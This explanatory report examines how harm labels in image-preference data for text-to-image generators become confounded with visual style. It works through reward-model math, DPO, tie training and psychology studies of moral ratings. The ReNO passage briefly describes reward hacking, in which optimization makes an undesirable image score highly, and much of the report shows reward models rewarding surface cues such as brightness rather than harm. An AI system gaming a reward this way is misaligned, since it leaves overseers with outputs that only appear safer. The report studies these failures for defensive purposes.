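# Confounding of Safety and Aesthetic Style in Image Preference Data

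## How raters' judgments reach an image generator

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Developers first train it on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Then they often tune it to make pictures people like more, or to make fewer harmful ones. Much of this tuning depends on raters, who look at images, often two at a time, and say which is better or whether one is unacceptable. Their answers become training data.

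A rater judging whether an image is harmful also sees whether it is dark or bright, painted or photographic, carefully composed or blurry, and any of this may sway the judgment. Harmful images may also tend to look a certain way. In either case, a generator could learn to avoid that look while still producing harmful images. Finding out whether this happens requires knowing how a rater's click changes an image model.

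### From noise to a picture

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. Training mixes random noise ε into a real image x₀, giving a corrupted image x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε. As t grows, noise replaces more of the image until only noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise in the corrupted image by minimizing the squared error of its prediction.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how the picture's coarse structure emerges first and its fine detail later. The network also takes the prompt as input, so the words steer what appears. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, which makes it easy to produce two candidates and ask somebody to choose between them.

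This training doesn't account for whether people like the resulting images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists four common problems with generated images: missing parts of the prompt, malformed bodies, unappealing style, and toxic or biased content. It proposes using human feedback to address all four, so the same procedure covers both taste and harm from the start.

### From a click to a score

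The basic unit of that feedback is the preference pair: two images, usually for one prompt, with a label for the better one. From many such pairs a developer trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

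Suppose image A scores 2 and image B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 if the rater chose A, or narrows it in proportion to 0.73 if the rater chose B. In each case, the number is the probability the model gave to the image the rater didn't choose. Published reward models use loss functions that look different, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common ones have the same objective.

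The label records which image the rater preferred, but not why. A rater may reject one image because it is badly lit and another because it shows a wound, and both judgments contribute to the same score.

The labels are also noisy. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model called PickScore on choices made by users of an image-generation website. PickScore matched those users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Human annotators who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%.

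### What developers do with the score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, find that reward models are used at nearly every stage of image generation: filtering training data, fine-tuning, adjusting the starting noise, choosing among finished images, and evaluating the result.

Raters' judgments can first reach an image generator when its training data is filtered. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Preference Score v2* that an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good an image looks, helped clean the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Ma and colleagues used one to choose real photographs for their own preference dataset, keeping the top tenth in each category. They first had to retrain it because the open-source version strongly favoured oil paintings, a kind of bias that can shape a dataset before any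 rater sees it.

The simplest way to use a preference score after generation is to select among the finished images. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human judges preferred the selected image to an ordinary single output 71.4% of the time.

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution given by Lai and colleagues, the new probability of an image is the old one multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the image's score, up to a constant for each prompt. If two images score one point apart, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring image by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β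 = 0.5. This factor is the same whether the extra point came from what the image depicts or from its lighting.

Xu and colleagues used a more direct method, which they call ReFL. It sends the gradient of the reward score straight into the generator at a step chosen at random from roughly the last ten of forty. At earlier steps, the picture is too rough for its score to predict the final quality well.

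Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It turns the formula above around: if tuning raises an image's probability relative to the original generator, that increase can itself serve as the image's score. Put into Bradley–Terry, this gives a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs alone:

loss = −log σ( β·[ log(p_new(winner)/p_old(winner)) − log(p_new(loser)/p_old(loser)) ] )

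Calculating the probability of a complete image takes too much computation in a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to the winner and the loser, and compares how well the tuned network and a frozen copy of the original predict that noise. Training then improves the tuned network's prediction on the winner relative to the loser. Developers still run DPO on old user choices. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts the method to generators that need only a few denoising steps, uses Pick-a-Pic's second version, which has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. Whatever influenced those users' choices also influences the generator, without an explicit intermediate score that anyone could inspect.

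Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, leave the generator frozen and change the starting noise. They use generators that turn noise into an image in one step, which makes it practical to trace the reward score back to the noise. Each round moves the noise a little in the direction that raises the score:

ε_new = ε + η·∇[ K(ε) + Σ λᵢ·rᵢ(image, prompt) ]

Here η is the step size, the λs weight several reward models, and K keeps the noise close to the noise used to train the generator. The optimization runs for up to 50 rounds, which takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. Optimizing too hard leads to reward hacking, in which an undesirable image receives a high score. Eyring and colleagues combine reward models and stop early to avoid this. Abdel Magid and colleagues use ReNO to probe reward models. Because the generator stays fixed, a consistent drift in its images suggests something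 the reward model scores highly.

### Preference, beauty and harm

These methods train on whatever labels they are given, so the results depend heavily on what raters were asked to judge. "Which do you prefer?", "How good does it look?" and "How harmful is it?" are separate questions. A grim war photograph can be both beautiful and disturbing, and a person may prefer it to a bland one for that reason. Raters for the large public datasets mostly answered the first two questions, and only ImageReward's raters also answered the third.

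| Dataset | Who judges | What raters do | Where harm comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Website users, on their own prompts | Choose the preferred image of two, or a tie | Only in filters and user bans |
| HPD v2 | 57 contract workers | Rank images by aesthetic appeal, weighing quality and prompt match | Only in filters on the prompts |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair | Choose the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and prompt match | No criterion in the guideline |
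| ImageReward | Staff of an annotation company | Rank images by prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness | An explicit criterion |

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes Pick-a-Pic's instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of phrases associated with NSFW content ("not safe for work", mainly sexual and sometimes violent material) and banned users who generated it, but they acknowledge that some remains. A click on such an image doesn't show whether the user thought it harmful. A user who asked for a lurid image may well have preferred the more lurid of two results.

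For the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), Wu and colleagues told raters to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Raters were to place an attractive, well-formed image above a distorted or blurry one, even if the second fit the prompt better. For example, if the prompt was for a cat with two horns, a clean picture of a cat with elf ears would rank above a badly deformed alternative. If the images were otherwise close, the better match to the prompt would rank higher. Harm had little chance to affect these rankings because the team had removed prompts with high NSFW scores and then passed the rest through a stricter safety checker. The HPDv3 guideline also emphasizes looks. It includes the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and lists detail, artistry and aesthetics as other factors to weigh. *Position* (2025) reports that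 HPSv3, the reward model trained on HPDv3, gives low scores to professional photographs with a deliberately unpolished look, even when the prompt specifies that look. This finding is about taste and doesn't show how HPSv3 scores harm.

ImageReward comes closest to a safety dataset. Mannering and colleagues describe its instructions as the least concerned with personal taste or aesthetics among the datasets they considered. But its fidelity scale still includes beauty, since the top mark is for "beautiful and coordinated pictures". Raters tick boxes for sexual content, violence, defamation of groups or psychological discomfort, but don't score harm on a scale. They give marks from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and then rank all the images for the prompt. The four numbered trade-off rules place both fidelity and harmlessness above prompt match but don't rank the two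 against each other, so raters must use their own judgment to choose between an attractive, harmful image and an ugly, harmless one.

One of ImageReward's rules makes the harm label depend on style. Nudity is acceptable if the prompt calls for artistic creation, but a violation "in the case of real people". The people in generated images are not real, so a rater can judge by little except the prompt and whether the picture looks like a photograph. Raters who label an image differently because of its medium are therefore following the rule rather than showing bias.

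The rankings probably also contain fewer informative comparisons about harm than the instructions suggest. Raters could skip a limited number of tasks that made them uncomfortable, such as those involving gore or pornography. Xu and colleagues also found that toxic, sexual and violent content came mainly from the prompts. Since each ranking compares images for the same prompt, both images in a pair will often contain the harmful content, so its presence cannot explain why raters preferred one.

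In some studies, raters judge only harm. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), they gave their opinion on "the harmfulness or the offensiveness" of generated images and were encouraged to draw on their own values and experience. *FVH-Bench* (2026) uses a narrower protocol, in which three raters per image judge how fully it realizes a harmful function named in advance and, separately, how effectively it would serve that function. Neither wording mentions beauty, which may reduce the influence of an image's looks, since Mannering and colleagues found that wording matters for judgments of faces. But raters still see the whole image, so its looks may still affect their judgments.

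### When look and content travel together

Style here means the medium, colour, lighting and composition of an image, as opposed to what it depicts. Problems arise when style and content vary together. For example, suppose agents photograph expensive houses for sale professionally on sunny days, while owners photograph cheap ones on a phone under grey skies. Someone who learns to guess prices from these pictures may rely on blue sky. Their guesses will be good as long as the pattern holds, but they will misjudge an expensive house photographed in the rain.

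Price and weather are confounded in those photographs because they vary together, so nobody can tell from the pictures alone which of them drives the guesses. In safety data, the equivalent of the blue sky is a surface cue, a visible property that accompanies harm but is not itself the harm. Darkness could be one if most of the violent images in a dataset were dark. Content can cause the same problem. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an unsafe picture that shows nudity, a woman and a forest. Training that simply pushes a generator away from this picture doesn't specify which of the three to remove, so the generator may lose women and forests along with the nudity.

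A look can get from the rater's screen into a generator's output only by way of three links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **From look to label.** Raters judge an image as more or less harmful because of its style, with the harmful content held fixed.
2. **From label to model.** A reward model or safety classifier (a model that labels images safe or unsafe) picks up the look from the labels and scores new images by it.
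3. **From model to generator.** Tuning or steering with that model changes the look of the generator's pictures and leaves some of the harm in place.

DPO merges the last two links, since the generator learns directly from the labels. The links can also fail separately. Individual raters' quirks may cancel out over thousands of labels and never reach the model. Raters may also label harm perfectly, and the model may still learn to treat darkness as a sign of harm because the dark images in its data were the harmful ones. Whether the raters are biased therefore doesn't settle whether the generator is.

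No known study traces all three links for safety. Mannering and colleagues trace them for image quality, from raters who favour attractive faces, to reward models that score such faces higher, to generators that produce more of them.

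## What training learns when harm and style vary together

A generator can learn to avoid a look even if its raters care only about harm. Suppose images differ in just two ways. Write h = 1 for a harmful image and h = 0 for a safe one, and d = 2 for a dark image and d = 0 for a bright one. Darkness gets the larger number because it is so conspicuous: it changes almost every pixel, while a weapon may fill one corner. The reward model takes off points for both:

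r = −(w_harm·h + w_dark·d)

In every training pair, a safe bright image competes with a harmful dark one, and raters choose the safe image 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry that corresponds to a score gap of 2, since σ(2) is about 0.88. The safe image scores 0, so the weights fit the data whenever

w_harm + 2·w_dark = 2

Many different weights on harm and darkness predict the raters' choices equally well. For example, (2, 0) penalizes only harm, (0, 1) penalizes only darkness, and (−1, 1.5) rewards harm. A million more image pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes what a reward model infers as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

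Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, express this as a causal inference condition they call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant properties to have some chance of appearing in the data. Here, harmful bright images and safe dark images never appear.

Each pair differs by 1 in harm and by 2 in darkness, so each step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Starting from zero, the weights end at 0.4 for harm and 0.8 for darkness. Harm now contributes 0.4 to the gap, and darkness contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, rely on the same property of gradient descent for models trained on squared error.

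That split depends on how conspicuous darkness is. If dark and bright images differed by s instead of 2, darkness would account for s²/(1 + s²) of the gap, which is half for s = 1, 80% for s = 2 and 90% for s = 3. No known study estimates s for real safety data, but Bombari and Mondelli tested the general idea on photographs of boats and trucks. They made the backgrounds harder to learn by evening out the dominant patterns in them, and their models then relied on the backgrounds less.

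A real reward model has far more than two weights and might rely on darkness even more heavily. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network trained on a task where the correct answer depends on a combination of inputs, but a simpler feature correlates with it. The simple feature competes with the correct one and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. Harm often depends on a combination too, such as who is doing what to whom, whereas a model can detect darkness from average brightness.

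### What tuning does with these scores

Park and colleagues write out in full the ideal tuning rule, in which a smaller β means harder tuning:

p*(image) = p(image)·e^(r/β) / Z

where p is the original probability and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original generator makes four types of image equally often, and β = 1.

| Image type | Score r | e^r | Share before | Share after |
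|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, bright | 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| Harmful, bright | −0.4 | 0.67 | 25% | 33% |
| Safe, dark | −1.6 | 0.20 | 25% | 10% |
| Harmful, dark | −2.0 | 0.14 | 25% | 7% |

Dark images fall from 50% of the output to 17%, but harmful images fall only from 50% to 40%, so most of the change is in the lighting.

Tuning harder doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes dark images. With β = 0.5, dark images fall to 4% and harmful ones to 31%. Lowering β to 0.2 cuts harmful images to 12%, but leaves only about one image in 3,000 dark.

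A developer could easily miss this if the test images come from the same source as the training pairs, because those images are all either safe and bright or harmful and dark. Among those two types, the share of harmful images falls from 50% to 12%, so tuning seems to have removed about three quarters of the harm. Across all four combinations of harm and brightness, it removed only a fifth.

### A two-by-two test

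The error shows up on combinations of harm and style that are missing from the training data. A matched pair is two images that differ in harmful content and as little as possible in anything else, such as two bright images of which one is harmful. A crossed pair reverses the usual association between harm and style, here by comparing a harmful bright image with a safe dark one.

| Weights (harm, darkness) | Safe image preferred: training pair | Safe image preferred: matched pair | Safe image preferred: crossed pair | Harmful share after tuning |
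|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 88% | 60% | 23% | 40% |
| 0, 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

With the weights that gradient descent finds, the model prefers the harmful image in a crossed pair 77% of the time.

Matched pairs can't reveal the model's error when an evaluation counts only which image scores higher, as evaluations often do. With weights of 0.4 and 0.8, the safe image in a matched pair always scores higher, so the model would get a perfect mark. The error shows up only in the size of the gap, which is 0.4 when it should be 2. Crossed pairs reveal the error even when the evaluation counts only wins.

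A fuller test uses all four types of image to calculate three numbers. The effect of harm is the average drop in score from safe to harmful images of the same style, which is 0.4 here. The effect of style is the average drop from bright to dark images with harm held fixed, which is 1.6 here. The interaction is the drop that harm causes in dark images minus the drop it causes in bright ones. It is zero in this example because the two penalties add.

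The same design works at each stage from rater to generator. Researchers can ask raters how harmful the four types are, compare a reward model's scores for them, or count how often a generator produces each type before and after tuning. Similar tests already exist for text. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which includes 441 safety items and sets substance against polished style, so that a reward model does well only if it rewards substance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut partly by performance on conflicting examples.

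### When the pattern has exceptions

Real datasets contain some bright harmful images and some dark safe ones, and these exceptions provide nearly all the information a model can use to tell harm from darkness. If the harmful image is the brighter one in 1% of 10,000 pairs, the model has 100 examples from which to learn the difference.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what happens to reward models as exceptions to a correlation in the training data become rarer. They used text responses scored separately for truthfulness and instruction following, and built a preference label that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data and tested each reward model on data where the correlation was negative.

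| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at that measure would see little wrong. Both properties affected the label in this experiment, so the problem is milder than it would be with a cue that has no bearing on harm.

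More data of the same kind can help in principle. Bombari and Mondelli prove that ordinary linear regression learns almost no reliance on a surface feature when there is enough data, the correlation is imperfect and there is no penalty on large weights. But adding such a penalty brings the reliance back, and they show that a simplified model of very wide networks behaves as if it had one even when nobody adds it. The penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data also produces some reliance, because a surface feature such as a blue background helps to identify boats when the boats in the test set are also on blue water.

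Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion about DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. Using a linear approximation, they prove that DPO generally puts weight on surface features, even with unlimited data and raters who ignore those features. By their equations, the weight is zero if the average difference in the surface feature is exactly what the difference in the real feature would predict. For images, this would require that darkness add no information about the label beyond the model's own measure of harm. That seems unlikely in practice, because the model's measure is imperfect and darkness can supply some of the information it misses.

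Their experiments fit the more pessimistic view. A small neural network got only about 25% of comparisons right when the surface correlation was reversed, and *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, the team's plain-language account, reports that accuracy barely changed from 2,000 to 128,000 training pairs. They also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's value. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held and 64% when it was reversed.

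Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in surface features, with the winner chosen at random. In the worked example, a tie could pair a safe bright image with a safe dark one. The loss on such a pair is lowest when both images score the same, which forces the weight on darkness to zero, and the original pairs then force the weight on harm to 2. Adding ties raised the hotel model's accuracy on reversed data from 64% to 87% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary data. Crossed pairs can also serve as training data. Ties push the weight on darkness no further than zero, but the plain-language account warns that too many crossed pairs can reverse the bias, so that a model starts to favour dark images.

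*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests safety directly, though still in text. The experiment used pairs in which the safe response always wins, and added an emoji a different number of times to each response. The safe response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 randomly chosen ties in the training data, the model preferred the safe response in 59.3% of test pairs. Choosing the ties on which the original model had the strongest preference raised this to 68.4%. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to emojis, since a small model will misjudge some responses anyway. Still, the raters' labels were entirely about safety, and reducing the influence of a meaningless symbol improved the results.

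### Where the association comes from

Harm and darkness can come to go together in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

Mannering and colleagues found that raters judging image quality favour attractive faces. If raters similarly judge a dark image more harmful than a bright one with the same content, then darkness is one of the causes of the harm label. More labels from the same raters would reproduce the bias, even on crossed pairs. Ties would also be affected, because someone has to judge that two images are equally harmful. The labels need some check other than the raters' overall impression, such as a record of what each image was designed to contain.

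Asking raters for their reasons may also help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tried this with preferences about simulated robot tasks. Reward models trained in the usual way soon stopped improving as comparisons were added, while the one that used stated reasons kept improving. However, a rater who doesn't notice the influence of the lighting won't mention it.

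**Harmful prompts influence the style of an image.** A prompt for a street attack at night will mostly give dark pictures. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar effect in text, where questions about work tend to get formal answers, so informal answers to them are rare. No known study measures how strong the effect is in image generators. It should matter less when both images in a pair come from the same prompt, because both will usually be dark. This doesn't help a safety classifier, which learns from single images rather than pairs.

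Sometimes the harmful content itself creates the visual style, as when blood makes an image red. This violates an assumption behind some proposed corrections. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, assumes in its theoretical justification that surface attributes are not effects of the attributes that matter.

Prompts can also be confounded with the question raters are answering. In a well-known text dataset, raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on requests meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on this data, then tested them with the questions swapped, on harmlessness for ordinary requests and helpfulness for provocative ones. Accuracy fell to just under 55%, not much better than guessing. An image dataset could have the same weakness if its raters judged beauty on everyday prompts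 and harm on lurid ones.

**The pairs were built with both differences.** A developer may create a safe partner for a harmful image by replacing the unsafe words in its prompt. Park and colleagues found that this often changes unrelated parts of the picture as well, which is why they edit the harmful image instead. Another shortcut is to take all the safe images from one generator and all the harmful ones from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what this does to a dataset. If one generator's outputs always win, a surface feature on its own predicts the winner with accuracy

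½ + ½·|p_winner − p_loser|

where the two p's are how often each generator's outputs have the feature. Suppose 10% of the safe generator's images are dark and 70% of the harmful generator's are. Darkness then predicts the label 80% of the time, however many pairs the developer collects.

Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on real text data to tell winning answers to maths problems from losing ones using only formatting, such as bold type. When the answers came from two fixed language models, the classifier scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, on a measure where chance is 50%. Drawing answers from many models weakens this kind of link but doesn't remove a correlation that runs through the whole population of models, as would happen if safer image generators also tended to produce brighter pictures.

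The same check would be easy to run on image safety data by training a classifier on colour, brightness and medium alone and measuring how well it predicts the safety label. A high score would show that the labels correlate with visual style, but not why, since biased raters and badly built pairs could each produce this result.

**The look is part of the harm.** Here the reward model should take the look into account, unlike in the other three cases.

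### When appearance does some of the harm

The style of an image can change how harmful it is. If an image shows a politician taking a bribe that never happened, viewers may take a photorealistic version for evidence, while most will read a cartoon version as satire.

*FVH-Bench* focuses on harms of this kind, which depend on what an image enables as well as what it depicts. Its examples include false claims made credible by realistic, official-looking formatting. They also include a cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication, where the child-friendly style may make the advice seem normal and encourage children to follow it. Because either style can increase harm, no fixed penalty on realism or cartoons would be right for both cases.

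Removing all dependence on style would also be a mistake. Suppose the photorealistic forgery deserves a penalty of 4 points and the cartoon a penalty of 1, while a harmless scene deserves none in either style. A reward model that ignores style must give both forgeries the same penalty. The best compromise is 2.5, which is 1.5 points too lenient on the photorealistic version and 1.5 points too harsh on the cartoon. Training on ties would cause this error if someone labelled the two forgeries as equally harmful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward should be insensitive to attributes that don't affect its true value, and gives stylistic bias as an example. The principle is sound, but applying it requires knowing in advance which attributes those are, and for images that depends on the content.

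The two-by-two test can help tell the cases apart. In the worked example, the model took 1.6 points off every dark image, including safe ones, and the interaction was zero. A penalty on harmless images is good evidence that the model is using a surface cue. With the forgery, style changes the score of the harmful scene by 3 points but doesn't change the score of the harmless one, so the interaction is large. This is weaker evidence that style affects the harm itself, because raters might also let grim lighting sway them only when an image already looks suspicious. Deciding between the two explanations requires a separate measure of harm, such as how many viewers believe the forgery.

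*FVH-Bench* offers some evidence that a detector can take presentation into account without treating it as a warning sign in itself. It tested detectors on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same forms, so flagging every official-looking document would have produced many false alarms. Two general-purpose AI models caught 49.8% and 62.6% of the harmful images when they applied a broad safety policy in a single step. The same models caught 80.4% and 90.8%, with no false alarms, when they checked separately for relevant content, real harm and visual features that support the harm, and flagged an image only if all three were present and nothing in the context made it harmless. Part of the gain may come from the more detailed instructions, which also named the harmful functions to look for.

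## Moral ratings of photographs and the Q16 safety classifier

Testing whether an image's look affects harm labels requires pictures with measured visual properties and judgments from many people. The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 photographs rated for how moral or immoral their content is, comes close to meeting this requirement. SMID is also relevant to the second link, from labels to models, because Q16 was trained on its ratings. Q16 is a safety classifier that researchers use to measure how much harmful content image generators produce.

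### What SMID's raters judged

Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) built the *Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* for research in moral psychology. They paid 476 online workers to search Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for pictures of concepts such as cruelty, theft, generosity and wholesomeness, and added 362 pictures of their own. Other workers then removed pictures with famous people, prominent text or logos, and anything that wasn't a photograph, such as cartoons. The remaining 2,941 pictures went to 2,716 raters, about two thirds of them American online workers and the rest Australian psychology students. The raters made 820,525 judgments, about 35 per picture on each of eight scales.

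| Scale | What the rater judges | 1 means | 5 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | The image | Unpleasant or negative | Pleasant or positive |
| Arousal | The image | Calming | Exciting |
| Morality | What the image portrays | Immoral or blameworthy | Moral or praiseworthy |
| Care/harm | Whether the image brings care or harm to mind | Not at all | Very much |

The morality scale is the closest of these to a safety label because raters judge the content of the image, but none of the scales directly rates how harmful an image is. Both care and harm are at the upper end of the care/harm scale, so a nurse with a patient and a man beating a dog could both score 5. Valence and arousal are closer to what a viewer feels.

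Distress and blame don't always occur together. Every rater saw a photograph of a thunderstorm, which may be frightening although nobody is to blame for it. A cheerful recruitment picture for a violent group would be blameworthy without being distressing. An experiment showing that a change of style makes people feel better therefore doesn't show that they judge the picture less harmful.

Individual raters often disagreed. Crone and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from the pictures. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.60 for valence and morality, and below 0.40 for the other scales. Some pictures were ambiguous and could show, for example, either play-fighting or assault. Some raters probably agreed about what was happening but not about whether it was wrong.

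Averaging removes most of this noise. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the standard formula for the average of 35 ratings gives

35 × 0.4 / (1 + 34 × 0.4) ≈ 0.96

A tendency that most raters share, such as judging dark scenes a little more harshly, remains in the average rating and even raises the measured reliability.

### A weak association with appearance

Crone and colleagues also used regression to predict the ratings from physical properties of the photographs. They report "weak though nonetheless significant associations" between some visual features and the content ratings. The database lists each picture's average red, green and blue values, its luminance (a measure of brightness) and its proportions, so other researchers can control for them.

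In a sample this large, a correlation can be statistically significant and still be very small. With 2,941 pictures, a correlation of about 0.036 passes the usual 5% threshold but accounts for only 0.13% of the variance. Even a correlation of 0.1 would account for just 1%, and someone guessing from brightness alone whether a picture was in the better-rated or worse-rated half would be right about 53% of the time. Brightness would then be a much weaker cue than in a dataset where every harmful image is dark.

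An association can be stronger in part of the data than it is overall. For example, darkness might make a street scene look sinister but a candlelit dinner look intimate. These opposite effects on people's judgments would partly cancel across all the photographs.

The association may also come from photographers rather than raters, since photographers may choose black and white for a prison and bright colour for a children's party. Crone and colleagues acknowledge that the set leans towards subjects people like to photograph and share. Because they removed cartoons and other non-photographic images, SMID can't be used to test whether people judge a painted assault differently from a photographed one.

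They do warn researchers against assuming that appearance is harmless. Citing several experiments, they write that changing "seemingly irrelevant perceptual features" may influence both emotional and moral responses. Testing this requires changing the appearance while keeping the content fixed.

### The same picture, presented as art

Many experiments of this kind use the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a standard set of about 1,000 photographs that includes mutilated bodies, disasters and crime. The simplest design keeps the picture the same and changes what people are told about it. This tests the effect of believing that a picture is art rather than a record of a real event, which a painterly style might also convey, but it doesn't test the effect of colour or lighting.

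*Context effects on emotional and aesthetic evaluations of artworks and IAPS pictures* (Gerger, Leder and Kremer, 2014) reports an experiment in which IAPS photographs and real artworks were introduced either as art or as press photographs. Participants rated their liking, joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and shame for each picture, while sensors recorded the facial muscles used in smiling and frowning. The art label reduced joy and smiling but had little effect on the negative emotions or on frowning. People nevertheless liked artworks with negative content more when they thought of them as art. *When art is taken for real* (Kremer, 2011), a thesis supervised by Leder, used a similar design with 49 people and also found that they liked unpleasant pictures more under the art label.

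So a person may like a disturbing picture more without finding it any less disturbing. If an artistic style has the same effect as labeling a picture as art, it could help a gruesome image win a comparison in a preference dataset.

*Implicit emotion regulation in the context of viewing artworks* (Van Dongen, Van Strien and Dijkstra, 2016) found much the same pattern in 24 students. Each student saw 50 IAPS pictures described as photographs of real events and 50 described as paintings, digital renderings or scenes staged with actors. On a scale from 1 to 9, average liking was 4.57 for the supposed photographs and 4.85 for the supposed artworks. Liking rose from 2.92 to 3.35 for unpleasant pictures and from 6.23 to 6.35 for pleasant ones, but the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant. Ratings of how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were didn't differ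 between the labels.

The result for liking is fragile. The published F statistic of 1.76 doesn't match the p-value of 0.044, but the p-value does match the reported effect size, so the F value is probably a misprint. Van Dongen and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found a smaller response to the supposed artworks between 600 and 900 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Earlier researchers associated this response with sustained attention to emotional material.

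In a brain-imaging experiment, Kirk, Lilleholt and Freedberg (2020, *Cognitive framing modulates emotional processing through dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*) showed people 80 IAPS pictures, half aversive and half neutral. They told 19 participants that the pictures had hung in museums of contemporary art and another 20 that they showed real events. After the scan, participants rated how frightening each picture was, and the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly.

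In the group that believed the events were real, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, rose more steeply with a person's own fear ratings. But the average brain response to aversive pictures didn't differ between the groups, even at a more lenient statistical threshold. Gerger and colleagues found that the art label made joy less intense but hardly affected negative emotions, although Kirk and colleagues cite them as showing that it makes emotional experience less intense. A prestigious label may not even change how much people like ordinary paintings. In *Is it the picture or is it the frame?*, Silveira, Fehse and colleagues (2015) found no significant difference in liking among 17 people when paintings were attributed to the Museum of Modern Art instead of an adult education centre.

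In *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation*, Ma and Lauwereyns (2024) asked 30 participants for moral judgments of photographs from SMID, whereas the experiments above did not ask whether the pictures were harmful or wrong. Before each picture, participants saw a symbol that signaled something moral, signaled something immoral, or gave no information. They then rated the picture from −10 (very immoral) to +10 (very moral). Morally neutral pictures averaged 1.26 after a positive cue, 0.59 after an uninformative one and −0.26 after a negative one.

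The 1.5-point gap between positive and negative cues came from expectation alone, because the experimenters varied which pictures followed which cues. A grim visual style might also create an expectation. But its effect could be much smaller, because Ma and Lauwereyns told participants that the predictive cues were always right, whereas nobody tells raters that dark pictures will be immoral. Style would probably matter most for borderline images, where the content contradicts the expectation least.

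### The same picture with a different look

In *Brightness differences influence the evaluation of affective pictures*, Lakens, Fockenberg and colleagues (2013) made lighter and darker versions of the same neutral pictures and found that people evaluated the lighter ones more positively. They also found that the positive pictures in two standard collections, including IAPS, were brighter on average than the negative ones, so brightness and content are confounded in those collections. However, people rated how positive or negative the pictures seemed, and the pictures that were lightened and darkened weren't harmful.

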